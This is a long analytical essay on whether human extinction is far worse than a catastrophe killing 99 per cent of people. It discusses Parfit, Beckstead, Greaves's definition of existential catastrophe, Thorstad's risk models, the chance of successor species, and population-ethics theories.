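# Does human extinction deserve special attention compared with catastrophes that kill most people?

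## The question and the terms it needs

Much of the debate over whether human extinction deserves special attention goes back to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100 per cent. He took each to be worse than the one before, and asked whether the difference between peace and the 99 per cent war is greater than the difference between the two wars. He expected most people to say yes. He thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater", because only a war that kills everyone cuts off the rest of human history.

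Counting deaths cannot produce that answer. With a little over eight billion people alive, the 99 per cent war would leave about 80 million survivors, and killing them too would add only one death for every 99 before it. If the last step is so large, the reason must be what the survivors and their descendants would otherwise have done. Parfit does not describe what happens to the survivors, but his argument depends on their continuing something like the history that the war interrupted. Much of the later disagreement is about whether they would.

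According to *Derek Parfit*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, the comparison led many people in the movement to work on reducing the risk of extinction. Effective altruism tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Funders then had to decide how literally to take the comparison. Beckstead (2015) set out two answers in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* while working on the question for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving.

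A "level 2 focus" is Beckstead's term for the view that work on catastrophic risk should go almost entirely into preventing events that could kill everyone. Its supporters hold that the very long-term future outweighs every other moral consideration, and that humanity would eventually recover from anything short of extinction with its prospects more or less intact. Beckstead associated this view with the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, two research groups that studied threats to humanity's survival.

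Those who favour a "dual focus" reply that catastrophes with survivors are much more likely than extinction, and that the survivors might never fully recover, or might rebuild a civilisation with worse values. They conclude that the threat such catastrophes pose to the long-run future is not small compared with the threat from extinction, and that a sensible strategy covers both. Beckstead agreed, though he thought the argument was most open to dispute for advanced artificial intelligence.

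Both camps, as Beckstead describes them, give the distant future overwhelming weight, but they disagree about what happens after a disaster. Other people reject the view that the distant future matters that much, and moral theories differ widely on it.

### Extinction, near-extinction and recovery

Human extinction is the death of every human being, leaving no one to rebuild or have descendants. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a living population that has lost the ability to reproduce is not yet extinct, and that treating it as doomed requires further assumptions about biology and technology.

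A near-extinction catastrophe kills most people but leaves survivors who could continue the species. Parfit's 99 per cent war is the standard example. A global catastrophe is any event that kills a large share of the world's population, so the term covers extinction, near-extinction and many smaller disasters. Authors differ on how large the share must be. Beckstead's "level 1 event" is a chain of events that kills hundreds of millions of people, which today could mean as little as 3 or 4 per cent of humanity. He estimates that the 1918 influenza pandemic killed 3 to 5 per cent of the world's population. A claim about how easily humanity would recover may be true of a catastrophe that kills 3 per cent of people but false of one that kills 99 per cent.

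The phrase "global catastrophic risk" also meant different things to different people in the field, so Beckstead avoided it when he set out his two levels. His employer used it for risks that could change humanity's very long-term course for the worse, including extinction. Other specialists used it only for events that kill a substantial fraction of the population without causing extinction. A reference entry on the EA Forum instead calls a worldwide collapse of civilisation a global catastrophe if it is reversible and an existential catastrophe if it is not.

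Recovery, in its plainest sense, is the return of survivors to a technological civilisation. Sienicki and Sienicki use a weaker definition, which requires only that people keep or regain the capacity for a viable human future, even if today's institutions and technologies don't come back. Beckstead's "full" recovery is more demanding. He worries about a world that regains its laboratories and power stations after a long stall but has meanwhile lost its tolerance or its democratic institutions, or has fallen under a regime that advanced technology then makes permanent. That world would not meet his definition, even though technological civilisation had returned. Two researchers could therefore agree on how quickly farming and industry would return and still give different odds of recovery.

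### Why existential catastrophe is broader than extinction

The remaining term, existential catastrophe, is the most difficult. It means an event that destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had, whether or not everyone dies. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves examines several candidate definitions and shows why most writers settle on something like this one.

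Greaves begins with the simplest candidate definition of an existential catastrophe, the extinction of the human species, and amends it to "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". She specifies premature extinction because humanity will die out at some point whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will eventually be unable to support life. She drops the reference to the human species because our descendants could evolve until biologists classed them as a new species, and nothing terrible need have happened. On the amended definition, human extinction would not be an existential catastrophe if intelligent, sentient successors, perhaps ones that humans had built, went on to flourish after every human being had died.

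Even the amended version leaves out cases that worry people who study these risks. Greaves gives three.

- A nuclear war or pandemic drastically cuts the population. The survivors live at subsistence level, and advanced technological civilisation never re-emerges.
- A totalitarian regime uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the whole world, and most of the people who live afterwards have very poor lives.
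- Extreme climate change permanently lowers the number of people the Earth can support. Humanity lasts as long as it otherwise would have, with far fewer people alive at any one time.

Humanity survives in all of these cases, but, like extinction, they enormously reduce the total well-being that the future contains. Parfit's 99 per cent war becomes a case of collapse if the survivors never recover. His comparison therefore cannot settle the funders' dispute by itself, because whether a near-extinction catastrophe is also existential depends on what the survivors manage to do. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, similarly divides existential catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. Greaves's permanently smaller population fits awkwardly into that scheme, since civilisation survives and life in it need not be terrible.

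Greaves covers such cases by defining an existential catastrophe as any event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. Because nobody knows how the future will go, she measures badness using expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

One of her examples shows why we need to consider probabilities. A totalitarian government takes over the world, and there is about a 1 per cent chance that anyone will ever overthrow it. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a free future is worth 100, a future under the dictatorship 2, and immediate extinction 0. If a free future was certain before the takeover, the expected value of the future falls from 100 to 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 2, or just under 3. Nearly all the expected value is lost, even though the best possible future is still worth 100.

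This is awkward for the best-known definitions. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier proposed a similar definition. If "potential" means the best future that remains possible, the dictatorship with a small chance of escape destroys none of it, so Greaves rejects that reading. She argues that any workable meaning of "potential" amounts to expected value.

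Her test compares two losses. Write V for the expected value of humanity's future as things stand, V(C) for its expected value if the event C happens, and V(X) for its value if humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. Then C is an existential catastrophe when

V − V(C) > α × (V − V(X)),

where α is some large fraction. Dividing the loss from C by the loss from extinction gives the proportional loss, the share of the future's expected value that a catastrophe removes, with extinction set at 1. For the dictatorship in the example it is about 0.97. Greaves suggests that α might be 90 per cent but that 50 per cent would also be reasonable, and she accepts that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

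The threshold matters because an event can fall below it and still cause a large loss. Suppose a war kills 99 per cent of humanity and leaves a 10 per cent chance that civilisation never returns. Suppose also that a future without civilisation would be worth almost nothing, while a recovered one would be worth as much as before. The proportional loss is then about 0.1, so the war is not an existential catastrophe on Greaves's test at either value of α. A planner who considered only existential catastrophes would ignore this loss of about a tenth of the future's expected value.

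Greaves also considers judging events by how they actually turn out. The war in the last paragraph would then have a 10 per cent chance of being an existential catastrophe, and nobody could tell whether it was one until much later. If someone helped a stranger across the road, and the small changes in who meets whom and who is born led a century later to a permanent world dictatorship, helping the stranger would have been an existential catastrophe. Greaves calls this "arguably a little strange" but does not think it rules the approach out.

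A definition in terms of expected value must distinguish bad events from bad news. Suppose the world dictatorship is impossible to dislodge, but only its inner circle knows this and everyone else still has hope. When the truth comes out, the public's estimate of the future's value collapses, although the harm dates from the takeover. Greaves handles this by considering what an event would bring about, not what it would reveal, a procedure philosophers call counterfactual imaging. She applies it to the probabilities that the available evidence supports. Objective chances, which are probabilities that don't depend on what anyone knows, would also handle the case, but one would then have to decide which scientific level of description supplies them, and she finds this complication unhelpful. She adds that the loss should be permanent, which excludes a vast but brief episode of suffering after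 which life returns to normal.

Greaves concedes that the word "existential" fits some of these cases poorly, since a permanent dictatorship does not in itself threaten anyone's existence, but she keeps the word for continuity with earlier writing. More importantly, she notes that it is controversial whether extinction is enormously bad. If it is not, calling an event existential because it is nearly as bad as extinction is uninformative. Some theories of population ethics do not obviously imply that extinction is enormously bad, and some writers think humanity does so much harm to other animals that its early end would be an improvement. Someone who holds such a view can still regard permanent totalitarian rule as one of the worst disasters, but will need a standard other than extinction to say so.

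### How bad, how likely, and where to put the effort

Parfit compares how bad three outcomes would be. He stipulates that the wars happen and assigns them no probabilities. People arguing about priorities often draw conclusions about spending directly from his answer, without first addressing two further questions.

One is how likely each outcome is. Beckstead thought that for almost every hazard he knew of, with the possible exception of advanced AI, a catastrophe with survivors was far more probable than extinction. He believed that most people who favour a focus on extinction would agree. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of extinction this century is 1 in 1,000, that the chance of a global catastrophe with survivors is 1 in 20, and that a permanent failure to recover would be as bad as extinction. If survivors fail to recover one time in 50, the two dangers to the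 long-run future are equal, at 1 in 1,000 each. If they fail one time in 5,000, the danger from extinction is a hundred times larger. Parfit's judgement about the 99th and the 100th per cent could be right in both cases, which differ only in the chance of recovery. Beckstead guesses that recovery is much more likely than not, but describes his estimate as highly uncertain.

The other question is where extra effort would do the most good. There may be no useful way to reduce a terrible and likely danger, while a smaller one may have a cheap remedy that no one has yet funded. Greaves raises this point about the opposite of an existential catastrophe, an event that would raise the future's expected value as much as an existential catastrophe would lower it. She writes that whether it is worth trying to bring one about depends on whether any such event is plausible, how much people can do to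 make it more likely, and at what cost. The same holds for preventing disasters. Beckstead mentions two reasons of this kind why even someone who cares only about the long run might favour work on catastrophes with survivors. It may be much easier to win broad support for preventing them, and they may be easier to think about and prepare for. He sets both aside to argue from the long-term stakes alone. A funder dividing a budget cannot ignore them, and can reasonably accept Parfit's answer in full and still spend most of the money on disasters that some people would survive.

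## The argument that extinction is far worse because it ends the future

Parfit's claim about the last 1 per cent depends on several premises that he did not number. Laid out in order, the argument is this:

1. The lives of people who do not yet exist count when we compare outcomes.
2. If humanity survives, very many more people could live.
3. Their lives would be good on balance.
4. The survivors of a near-extinction catastrophe would probably recover and go on to have most of that future.
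5. Extinction cannot be reversed, and nothing of comparable value would take humanity's place.

Anyone who accepts all five claims should think that killing everyone is far worse than killing nearly everyone. Several moral theories deny that future lives count in this way. The argument also depends heavily on the claim that those lives would be good, since if they were miserable on balance, a larger future would be a stronger reason to welcome extinction. If we grant both claims for now, the remaining questions are largely factual: how long humanity would last, whether survivors would rebuild, and whether anything could replace us.

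### How many people might still live

Parfit gave few numbers, but he noted that the Earth would stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation is only a few thousand years old. A war that killed everyone might therefore cut off nearly all of civilised history. In *What's The Worst That Could Happen?*, the philosopher Simon Coghlan reads Parfit as mainly concerned with what people might do with that time. Parfit thought that religious assumptions had held ethics back and that it could now progress further than any other subject. If everyone died, nobody would ever work out what is right and wrong. This reason for preventing extinction doesn't depend on the future containing trillions of people.

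A year earlier, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1983) had estimated the size of the loss in *Nuclear war and climatic catastrophe*. He was writing about nuclear winter, the cold and darkness that smoke from burning cities might cause, which had convinced him that a nuclear war could kill everyone. Some people argued that the difference between several hundred million deaths and the death of every person was only a factor of ten. Sagan replied that this count left out everyone who would never be born. He assumed a constant population, lifespans of about 100 years, and a future of about ten million years, a typical span for a successful species. That is 100,000 successive lifetimes, or 500 trillion people if roughly 5 billion are alive at any time. This total is a million times the 500 million or so who might die in a smaller war, which matches the ratio Sagan gave for the stakes.

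Sagan compared extinction with wars that kill perhaps a tenth of humanity, and he assumed that everyone else would carry on. That is much harder to assume about the war in Parfit's comparison, which leaves one person in a hundred alive.

Nick Bostrom gave a larger figure in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). In a future he called conservative, humanity never leaves the Earth, its population holds at one billion, and it survives for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. In *The Precipice*, Ord began with the million years or so that a typical mammalian species lasts, which at today's population would hold about 80 trillion lives. He then considered much longer futures in which people settle other stars.

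These estimates all assume that nothing goes badly wrong for a very long time. Their population figures may also be too high, even Bostrom's conservative one. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023) points out in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that standard demographic models give a significant chance of a population well below one billion.

### What the last 80 million people add

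Apply Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives to Parfit's two wars. With 8 billion people alive, the 99 per cent war kills 7.92 billion and spares 80 million. Write p for the chance that the survivors recover. Suppose that recovery brings back the whole future and that failure brings back none of it, which ignores every future that returns in a damaged form. Then:

- the 99 per cent war costs 7.92 billion + (1 − p) × 10¹⁶ lives compared with peace;
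- extinction costs a further 80 million + p × 10¹⁶ lives.

| Chance of recovery | Lives lost in going from peace to the 99% war | Further lives lost in going from 99% to 100% | Further loss divided by first loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.92 × 10⁹ | 10¹⁶ | about 1.3 million |
| 99% | 10¹⁴ | 9.9 × 10¹⁵ | 99 |
| 90% | 10¹⁵ | 9 × 10¹⁵ | 9 |
| 50% | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| 10% | 9 × 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ | about 0.1 |

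The ratio is in the millions only if recovery is practically certain. A 1 per cent chance that the survivors never recover lowers it to 99, because 1 per cent of 10¹⁶ future people is far more than everyone now alive. Parfit's "very much greater" is still a fair description if the chance of recovery is 99 per cent, and arguably if it is 90 per cent. If the chance is below 50 per cent, his ranking reverses, because most of the expected loss then comes from the war that leaves survivors.

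Even in the bottom row, where the chance of recovery is one in ten, the survivors' deaths would mean an expected loss of 10¹⁵ future lives. The argument therefore gives an enormous reason to keep the last 80 million people alive at almost any value of p, but it supports treating extinction as fundamentally different from near-extinction only if p is high.

Retellings of Parfit's example often add the missing premise that the survivors would recover. In *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad says that after the 99 per cent war civilisation "could, and likely would, be rebuilt". Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* also uses the survivors' recovery to explain the comparison.

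### If the danger never falls

Bostrom concluded from his figure of 10¹⁶ future lives that lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would be worth at least 100 million lives (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸). Thorstad accepts the multiplication but calls the claim misleading, because humanity would have to survive ten million centuries in a row, not just this one, to reach 10¹⁶ lives. To have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of that, humanity would have to keep the risk in each century to no more than about 2 in a million. Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15 to 20 per cent, around 100,000 times higher.

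Ord, one of the best-known advocates of reducing existential risk, had already noticed the difficulty. In *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (2014), he presented a simple model in which cutting the risk has large but not overwhelming value, and used it to find out which further assumptions would make the value vast. Thorstad's full paper, *High risk, low reward*, varies this model.

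The model has three assumptions. Each century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, v. The risk of catastrophe in each century, r, never changes. Every catastrophe is an extinction, with nothing of value afterwards. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, this century and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

V = v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

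The last step uses the rule that q + q² + q³ + … adds up to q/(1 − q) when q is between 0 and 1. Here q is 1 − r.

Now suppose that a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves all later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century becomes 1 − (1 − f)r, and every term in the series grows in the same proportion. The future is then worth v[1 − (1 − f)r]/r. Subtract the original value:

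gain = v[1 − (1 − f)r − (1 − r)]/r = v(fr)/r = fv.

If r is 20 per cent, the future is worth 0.8v/0.2, or four centuries. Halving this century's risk to 10 per cent raises that to 0.9v/0.2, or 4.5 centuries, a gain of half a century. Eliminating this century's risk gains one century. If r is 2 per cent, the future is worth 49 centuries, but halving this century's risk still gains only half a century. The gain does not depend on r because cutting a bigger risk by the same proportion averts catastrophe more often, but saves a shorter future each time.

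In this model, the size of r makes no difference to the value of a proportional cut, and in most of Thorstad's variations a higher r makes prevention less valuable. Most people would expect a higher risk to make prevention more valuable. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and such an alarming number seems like a reason to spend more on prevention. His estimate is not only for extinction, though the introduction to 80,000 Hours' podcast episode *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* describes it as the chance of our future "being extinguished".

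Thorstad first measures cuts in percentage points. Lowering this century's risk from 20 to 19 per cent is worth 0.05v, while lowering it from 2 to 1 per cent is worth 0.5v. He then lets the value of a century grow over time, since later centuries might hold more people with better lives. If growth is linear, so that the next century is worth 2v and the one after it 3v, a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk gains 0.5v when the risk per century is 20 per cent and 50v when it is 0.2 per cent. If value grows with the square of time, the gains are 4.5v and 49,950v. Growth can therefore make prevention enormously valuable, but only for someone who thinks the risk is low. Thorstad also considers a project that lowers the risk in every future century. With a starting risk of 20 per cent and no growth in value, a permanent 10 per cent cut gains five-ninths of v, and a permanent 90 per cent cut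 gains 45v.

Thorstad leaves out catastrophes with survivors, but his model has consequences for Parfit's wars. If a century holds about 8 billion lives and r is 20 per cent, the expected future contains about 32 billion lives, roughly in addition to the people now alive. Bostrom's figure was 10¹⁶. If recovery is certain, the 99 per cent war destroys about 8 billion lives and extinction destroys another 32 billion. The further loss is four times the first, whereas on Bostrom's figure it would be about a million times. For the last 1 per cent to matter more than the first 99, the chance of recovery now has to exceed about 62 per cent. High background risk makes the people alive today a much larger part of what either war destroys, and it narrows the difference between the two wars.

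Assumptions about future risk can greatly change practical estimates. Thorstad reworks a calculation by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie (2017), who imagined spending $250 billion to lower the risk of biological catastrophe by 1 per cent. They assumed that humanity would otherwise number ten billion for a million years. In the most favourable of their three models, the programme costs between 12.5 cents and $5 for each year of life saved. When Thorstad adds a total risk from all causes of 20 per cent per century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. If the programme also lowers the risk for only one century, the cost is $250 to $1,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. But if the total risk is 1 per cent per century, the one-century programme costs $13 to $50, less than the charities. The other two models give costs in the thousands of dollars or more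 at both levels of risk.

*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) describes a parallel effect on behaviour, using an economic model in which people are impatient partly because they themselves may die and partly because everyone may. The risk of extinction makes it better to consume early, before the disaster, which weakens the incentive to prevent it. People who are not purely selfish can partly hedge against their own deaths by having children, but this is no hedge against extinction. The model describes incentives and leaves open whether people ought to respond as it predicts.

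### If the danger is temporary

One reply is that r will not stay at 20 per cent. Sagan later wrote of a "time of perils", which a civilisation enters when it acquires the technology to destroy itself and leaves if it learns to control that technology. If we are in such a period, preventing extinction now could secure a very long and safe future.

*High risk, low reward* includes a version of the model for this case. The risk stays at r for N centuries and then drops permanently to a lower level, s. A safe future is worth S = v(1 − s)/s, and cutting this century's risk by the fraction f gains

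fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × S.

The part before the plus sign covers the dangerous period and can never exceed v. In the other part, fr is the chance that the project averts a catastrophe this century, and (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ is the chance that humanity then survives the remaining dangerous centuries. Their product multiplies the value of the safe future. Thorstad works out the gain from a 10 per cent cut when r is 20 per cent:

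| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

So the danger has to pass soon, and the risk afterwards has to be very low. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper describes a dangerous period of under 50 centuries followed by a risk below 1 per cent, but those limits are far too loose. If the future only just met them, prevention would be worth hardly more than under constant risk.

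Thorstad illustrates why the period of high risk must be short by imagining a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, the person has a 64 per cent chance of surviving and good reason to take every precaution. If it lasts a year, the chance of survival is about 4 in 10³⁶, and the person would do better to enjoy the time left.

When both conditions hold, the formula again gives enormous numbers like Bostrom's. A billion-year future requires a later risk of around one in ten million per century. With that risk and two dangerous centuries, a 10 per cent cut is worth about 160,000 centuries, or 1.6 × 10¹⁴ lives at Bostrom's population of one billion.

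Even the lowest risk in Thorstad's table all but rules out a future of that length. At 0.01 per cent per century, humanity has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years, but only about a 10⁻⁴³⁴ chance of lasting a billion. A reader of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad's EA Forum version of the argument, objected that he was treating 0.01 per cent as small. *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a forum comment on a model by the research group Rethink Priorities, similarly objects to a risk that never drops below 1 in 10,000 per period. If the period is a year, the chance of lasting another million years is about 10⁻⁴³. Setting a minimum risk that high more or less assumes that no technological civilisation can last.

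The risk might fall this far if humanity grew wiser, as Sagan and Ord hoped. Thorstad finds this explanation short on detail, and tries to estimate how much one kind of wisdom, greater international unity, could achieve. If a country with 5 per cent of the world's people began to act for everyone, it would be acting for 20 times as many people as before, so its concern about extinction should grow by at most a factor of 20. For India and China, which each have more than 15 per cent, the factor would be less than seven. Such increases would be useful, but they would reduce the risk by much less than the argument requires.

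Thorstad regards Leopold Aschenbrenner's (2020) argument for the hypothesis as one of the best. In Aschenbrenner's growth model, consumption raises existential risk and spending on safety lowers it. As people get richer, extra consumption does them less good and they have more to lose, so a society that allocates its resources optimally moves workers and research into safety. Under a range of assumptions, the risk may rise for centuries but then falls towards zero fast enough to give humanity a real chance of lasting billions of years.

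Thorstad objects that the people most worried about extinction usually blame new technology for the danger, whereas in Aschenbrenner's model the danger comes from consumption. Safety research can also be dangerous. Techniques for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it, and Ord opposes developing them for that reason. Real societies also don't allocate resources optimally, since each country would prefer the others to pay for protection that benefits everyone. A commenter on the forum version states the optimistic view more simply, saying that richer people will keep buying safety until more of it would cost more than it is worth. How low the risk then goes depends on how much they value the future and how expensive safety becomes.

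Settling other planets would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk over the next century at one in ten thousand, a tiny part of the one in six he gives for all risks combined. A Mars colony would offer little protection in the near term against an engineered pandemic, because people could carry it there. Thorstad doesn't consider whether advanced AI might end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a single system capable of managing the risks. He says that question is too large for one paper, but leaving it out creates a sizeable gap, because many people who expect the danger to pass think it will happen in some such way.

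These objections leave the time of perils unproved, but an expected-value argument needs only a small probability that it is real. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01 per cent per century, and a 99 per cent chance that the risk stays at 20 per cent for ever. A 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is then worth 0.01 × 160v + 0.99 × 0.1v, or about 1.7v, and nearly all of that comes from the unlikely case. If the later risk in that case is one in ten million, the total is about 1,600v. The expected value of the future can therefore be enormous even if the future will probably be short. Someone who refuses to let small chances of huge gains settle a decision will reject this calculation, and will then have much less reason to treat extinction as a special case.

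### Whether another species could take our place

Extinction is plainly irreversible for *Homo sapiens*. It is less obviously irreversible for intelligent life on Earth, which is the subject of most versions of the argument. Greaves argues that the end of Earth's intelligent life would be an existential catastrophe even if an alien civilisation existed elsewhere. That reasoning does not cover a new intelligent species that evolved here, since it would also have originated on Earth.

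Greaves and William MacAskill wrote in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* that the chances of humanity re-evolving after extinction are "miniscule". A critic on the EA Forum replied that this overlooks other intelligent, conscious species that might evolve. If such a species is equally likely to appear in any given year, with an average wait of m years, and the Earth stays habitable for T more years, the chance that one appears in time is 1 − e^(−T/m). If T is a billion years, a new species is almost certain to appear when the average wait is 100 million years, but the chance falls to about 10 per cent when the wait is ten billion years and about 0.1 per cent when it is a trillion.

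We can't safely estimate m from the 66 million years between the end of the dinosaurs and the arrival of humans, because we could only have observed a planet on which intelligence evolved in time, however unlikely that was. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) build this selection effect into a statistical model of four transitions: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. They assume almost nothing about how long each transition should take, then update on when it occurred. They find that the expected times probably exceed the lifetime of the Earth, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. They also estimate that the brightening Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable for complex life in 0.8 to 1.3 billion years.

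That is weaker evidence against a successor than it seems. If humans died out and animals lived on, life, complex cells and sex would still exist, and only the transition to intelligence would have to happen again. The chance of a successor therefore depends on how difficult that transition is.

Opinion is divided on whether another intelligent species would evolve after humans. Charles Lineweaver's *Paleontological Tests* (2007) argues against what he calls the Planet of the Apes picture, in which other species would take the place humans left. He concludes that evolution does not converge on human-like intelligence as it does on some other traits. *The Case for Technosignatures* (2022) is more hopeful, noting that intelligence, tool use, communication and social behaviour are all common among animals. It adds that if the tendency to self-destruction is peculiar to humans, the next technological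 species might last longer than we did.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) challenge the pessimists most directly, in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*. The model they criticise attributes our late arrival to a few extremely improbable evolutionary steps. All eight sets of proposed steps that they compare include the origin of *Homo sapiens* or something close to it. Mills and colleagues suggest that no step was so improbable, and that complex life had to wait while the planet's surface slowly became suitable for it. If they are right, we would have more reason to expect another intelligent species after us, since the surface is suitable now. Popular Science's *New theory ups the odds that intelligent aliens exist* reports that some other intelligent life "could readily emerge" if we died out. Mills and colleagues are more cautious, and say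 that they have not refuted the older model. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* defends that model, partly because it offers the simplest explanation of why we see no sign of intelligence elsewhere.

How much a successor species would matter depends on the chance that one appears and the value of its future relative to ours. The product of the two, k, is the share of the future's value that we should expect to remain after extinction. A 50 per cent chance of a species whose future is half as valuable gives k = 0.25. If the chance of recovery from the 99 per cent war is 90 per cent, that war still destroys 10 per cent of the future's expected value, but the further loss from killing everyone falls from 90 to 65 per cent. The further loss is then 6.5 times as large as the loss from the 99 per cent war, rather than nine times. For the two losses to be equal, k would have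 to reach 0.8, which requires a successor that is very likely and has a future nearly as valuable as ours. Waiting 100 million years for a successor would also use up about a tenth of the time remaining on Earth.

The possibility of a successor matters more when comparing causes of extinction. *The Case for Technosignatures* notes that the odds of a second technological species depend strongly on how much else dies. A disease that killed only humans would leave chimpanzees and the rest of the biosphere in place. The impact that ended the Cretaceous period killed every land mammal heavier than about five kilograms, and Sagan feared that a large nuclear war could cause an extinction on that scale or worse. An AI system that killed everyone might prevent any later species from arising, or might itself be a successor of some kind. If, for illustration, an equally valuable successor had a 50 per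 cent chance of appearing after the disease and a 5 per cent chance after a similar impact, the disease would destroy half of the future's expected value and the impact 95 per cent, although both would kill the same number of people.

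## What different moral theories say is lost

All the calculations so far give a future life the same weight as a present one. Many moral philosophers reject that, and they disagree about what should replace it. Suppose the 80 million survivors of the 99 per cent war would recover. For each theory, we can ask what the world would lose, besides their lives, if they were killed too.

### Adding and averaging well-being

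On the total view, every additional good life makes the world better by the same amount, however many people there already are. If the survivors are killed too, the world therefore loses the well-being of everyone who would have descended from them.

The total view implies that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Critical-level theories try to avoid this by subtracting a fixed amount, c, from each person's well-being before adding up. Suppose that 10¹⁶ future people would have an average well-being of 10. If c is 4, their existence adds 6 × 10¹⁶ to the value of the world. If c is 12, it subtracts 2 × 10¹⁶, and extinction is the better outcome even though all of them would have been glad to be alive. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing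 Continued Human Survival*, gives the example of an economy run by digital copies of human minds, many of which exist for only minutes or hours to complete a single task. That future might be very good on the total view, but it would probably be a disaster on a critical-level theory.

On the average view, one outcome is better than another if the average well-being of everyone who ever lives is higher. Suppose that 100 billion people have lived so far, including those alive today, with an average well-being of 5, and that future people would average 8. A future of 10¹² people would raise the overall average to about 7.7, and a future of 10¹⁶ people would raise it to about 8. The larger future has ten thousand times as many people but raises the average by only about 0.3 more, so there is a limit to how bad it can be to lose future people. If future people would average 4, extinction could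 count as an improvement.

The average view can still support Parfit's judgement about the two wars, though for a strange reason. If the survivors of the 99 per cent war recover, its 7.92 billion early deaths barely change an average taken over 10¹⁶ people, so nearly all of the loss comes with extinction.

Funders face a choice between helping people now and making sure that others come after them. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, consider a case with 10 billion people alive now and 10¹⁷ possible future people, who would have an average well-being of 2. If nobody comes afterwards, raising the present generation's well-being from 1 to 1.5 lifts the average by 0.5. Securing the future lifts it by about 1, so this is only twice as good on the average view, but 40 million times as good on the total view.

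That gap shrinks once we include the background population, meaning everyone whose existence and well-being our choice does not affect. Suppose there are Z of them, with average well-being z, and we add n people with average well-being w. The overall average changes by

n(w − z)/(Z + n).

Adding n people with average well-being w to a population of Z people with average well-being z changes the average by n(w − z)/(n + Z). If n is much larger than Z, this is close to w − z, whatever n is. If Z is much larger than n, it is close to n(w − z)/Z, which grows in proportion to n. The average view then ranks outcomes in the same way as a critical-level theory, which adds up how far each person's well-being is above or below a fixed level, with that level set at z. Tarsney and Thomas prove that the same happens with theories on which extra lives matter less as the population grows. Several egalitarian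 theories approach a theory that adds up well-being but gives more weight to the badly off.

Real background populations may be large enough for this to matter. Tarsney and Thomas count the mammals that have lived since the dinosaurs died out and get more than 10¹³, even after reducing the total to allow for short lives and small brains. In their example, with a background population of 10¹³ at an average well-being of zero, securing the future becomes 4,000 times as good as helping the present generation. With 10²⁰, which a thousand other civilisations as large as our own future one might add up to, it is 40 million times as good, the same ratio as on the total view.

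A defender of the average view might refuse to count long-dead mammals and distant aliens because we can do nothing for them. Tarsney and Thomas answer that this abandons the aim of making the world as a whole better. Excluding them can also put people who share the same theory in conflict, because people living at different times will average over different populations.

However, this result also implies that extinction could be a loss even if future people were miserable. If most animals have had lives worse than nothing, z is negative, and adding human lives that are slightly less bad would raise the average. Parfit used a similar case against the average view, which would imply that people in torment could improve the world by having children who suffered slightly less than they did.

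### People who would never exist

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist. If everyone dies, the missing future is worse for nobody. Compared with a catastrophe that kills 99 per cent of people, extinction adds only the deaths of the remaining 1 per cent, with whatever fear and pain come with them. On this view, that additional loss is about a hundredth as bad as the deaths of the first 99 per cent.

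Such a view also makes it hard to condemn bad futures that people live to see. In his 1986 essay *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, Jeff McMahan considered the argument that risking nuclear war puts nothing at stake for future generations, since people who never exist lose nothing, whereas Soviet domination would harm them. He replied, following Parfit, that Soviet rule would change who met whom and when they conceived children, until eventually nobody alive would have existed without it. If their lives were worth living, they could not claim that it had made them worse off. The same holds for people born centuries after a near-extinction catastrophe. A strict person-affecting view therefore removes much of the long-run case for worrying about collapse, as well as the case for a special focus on extinction.

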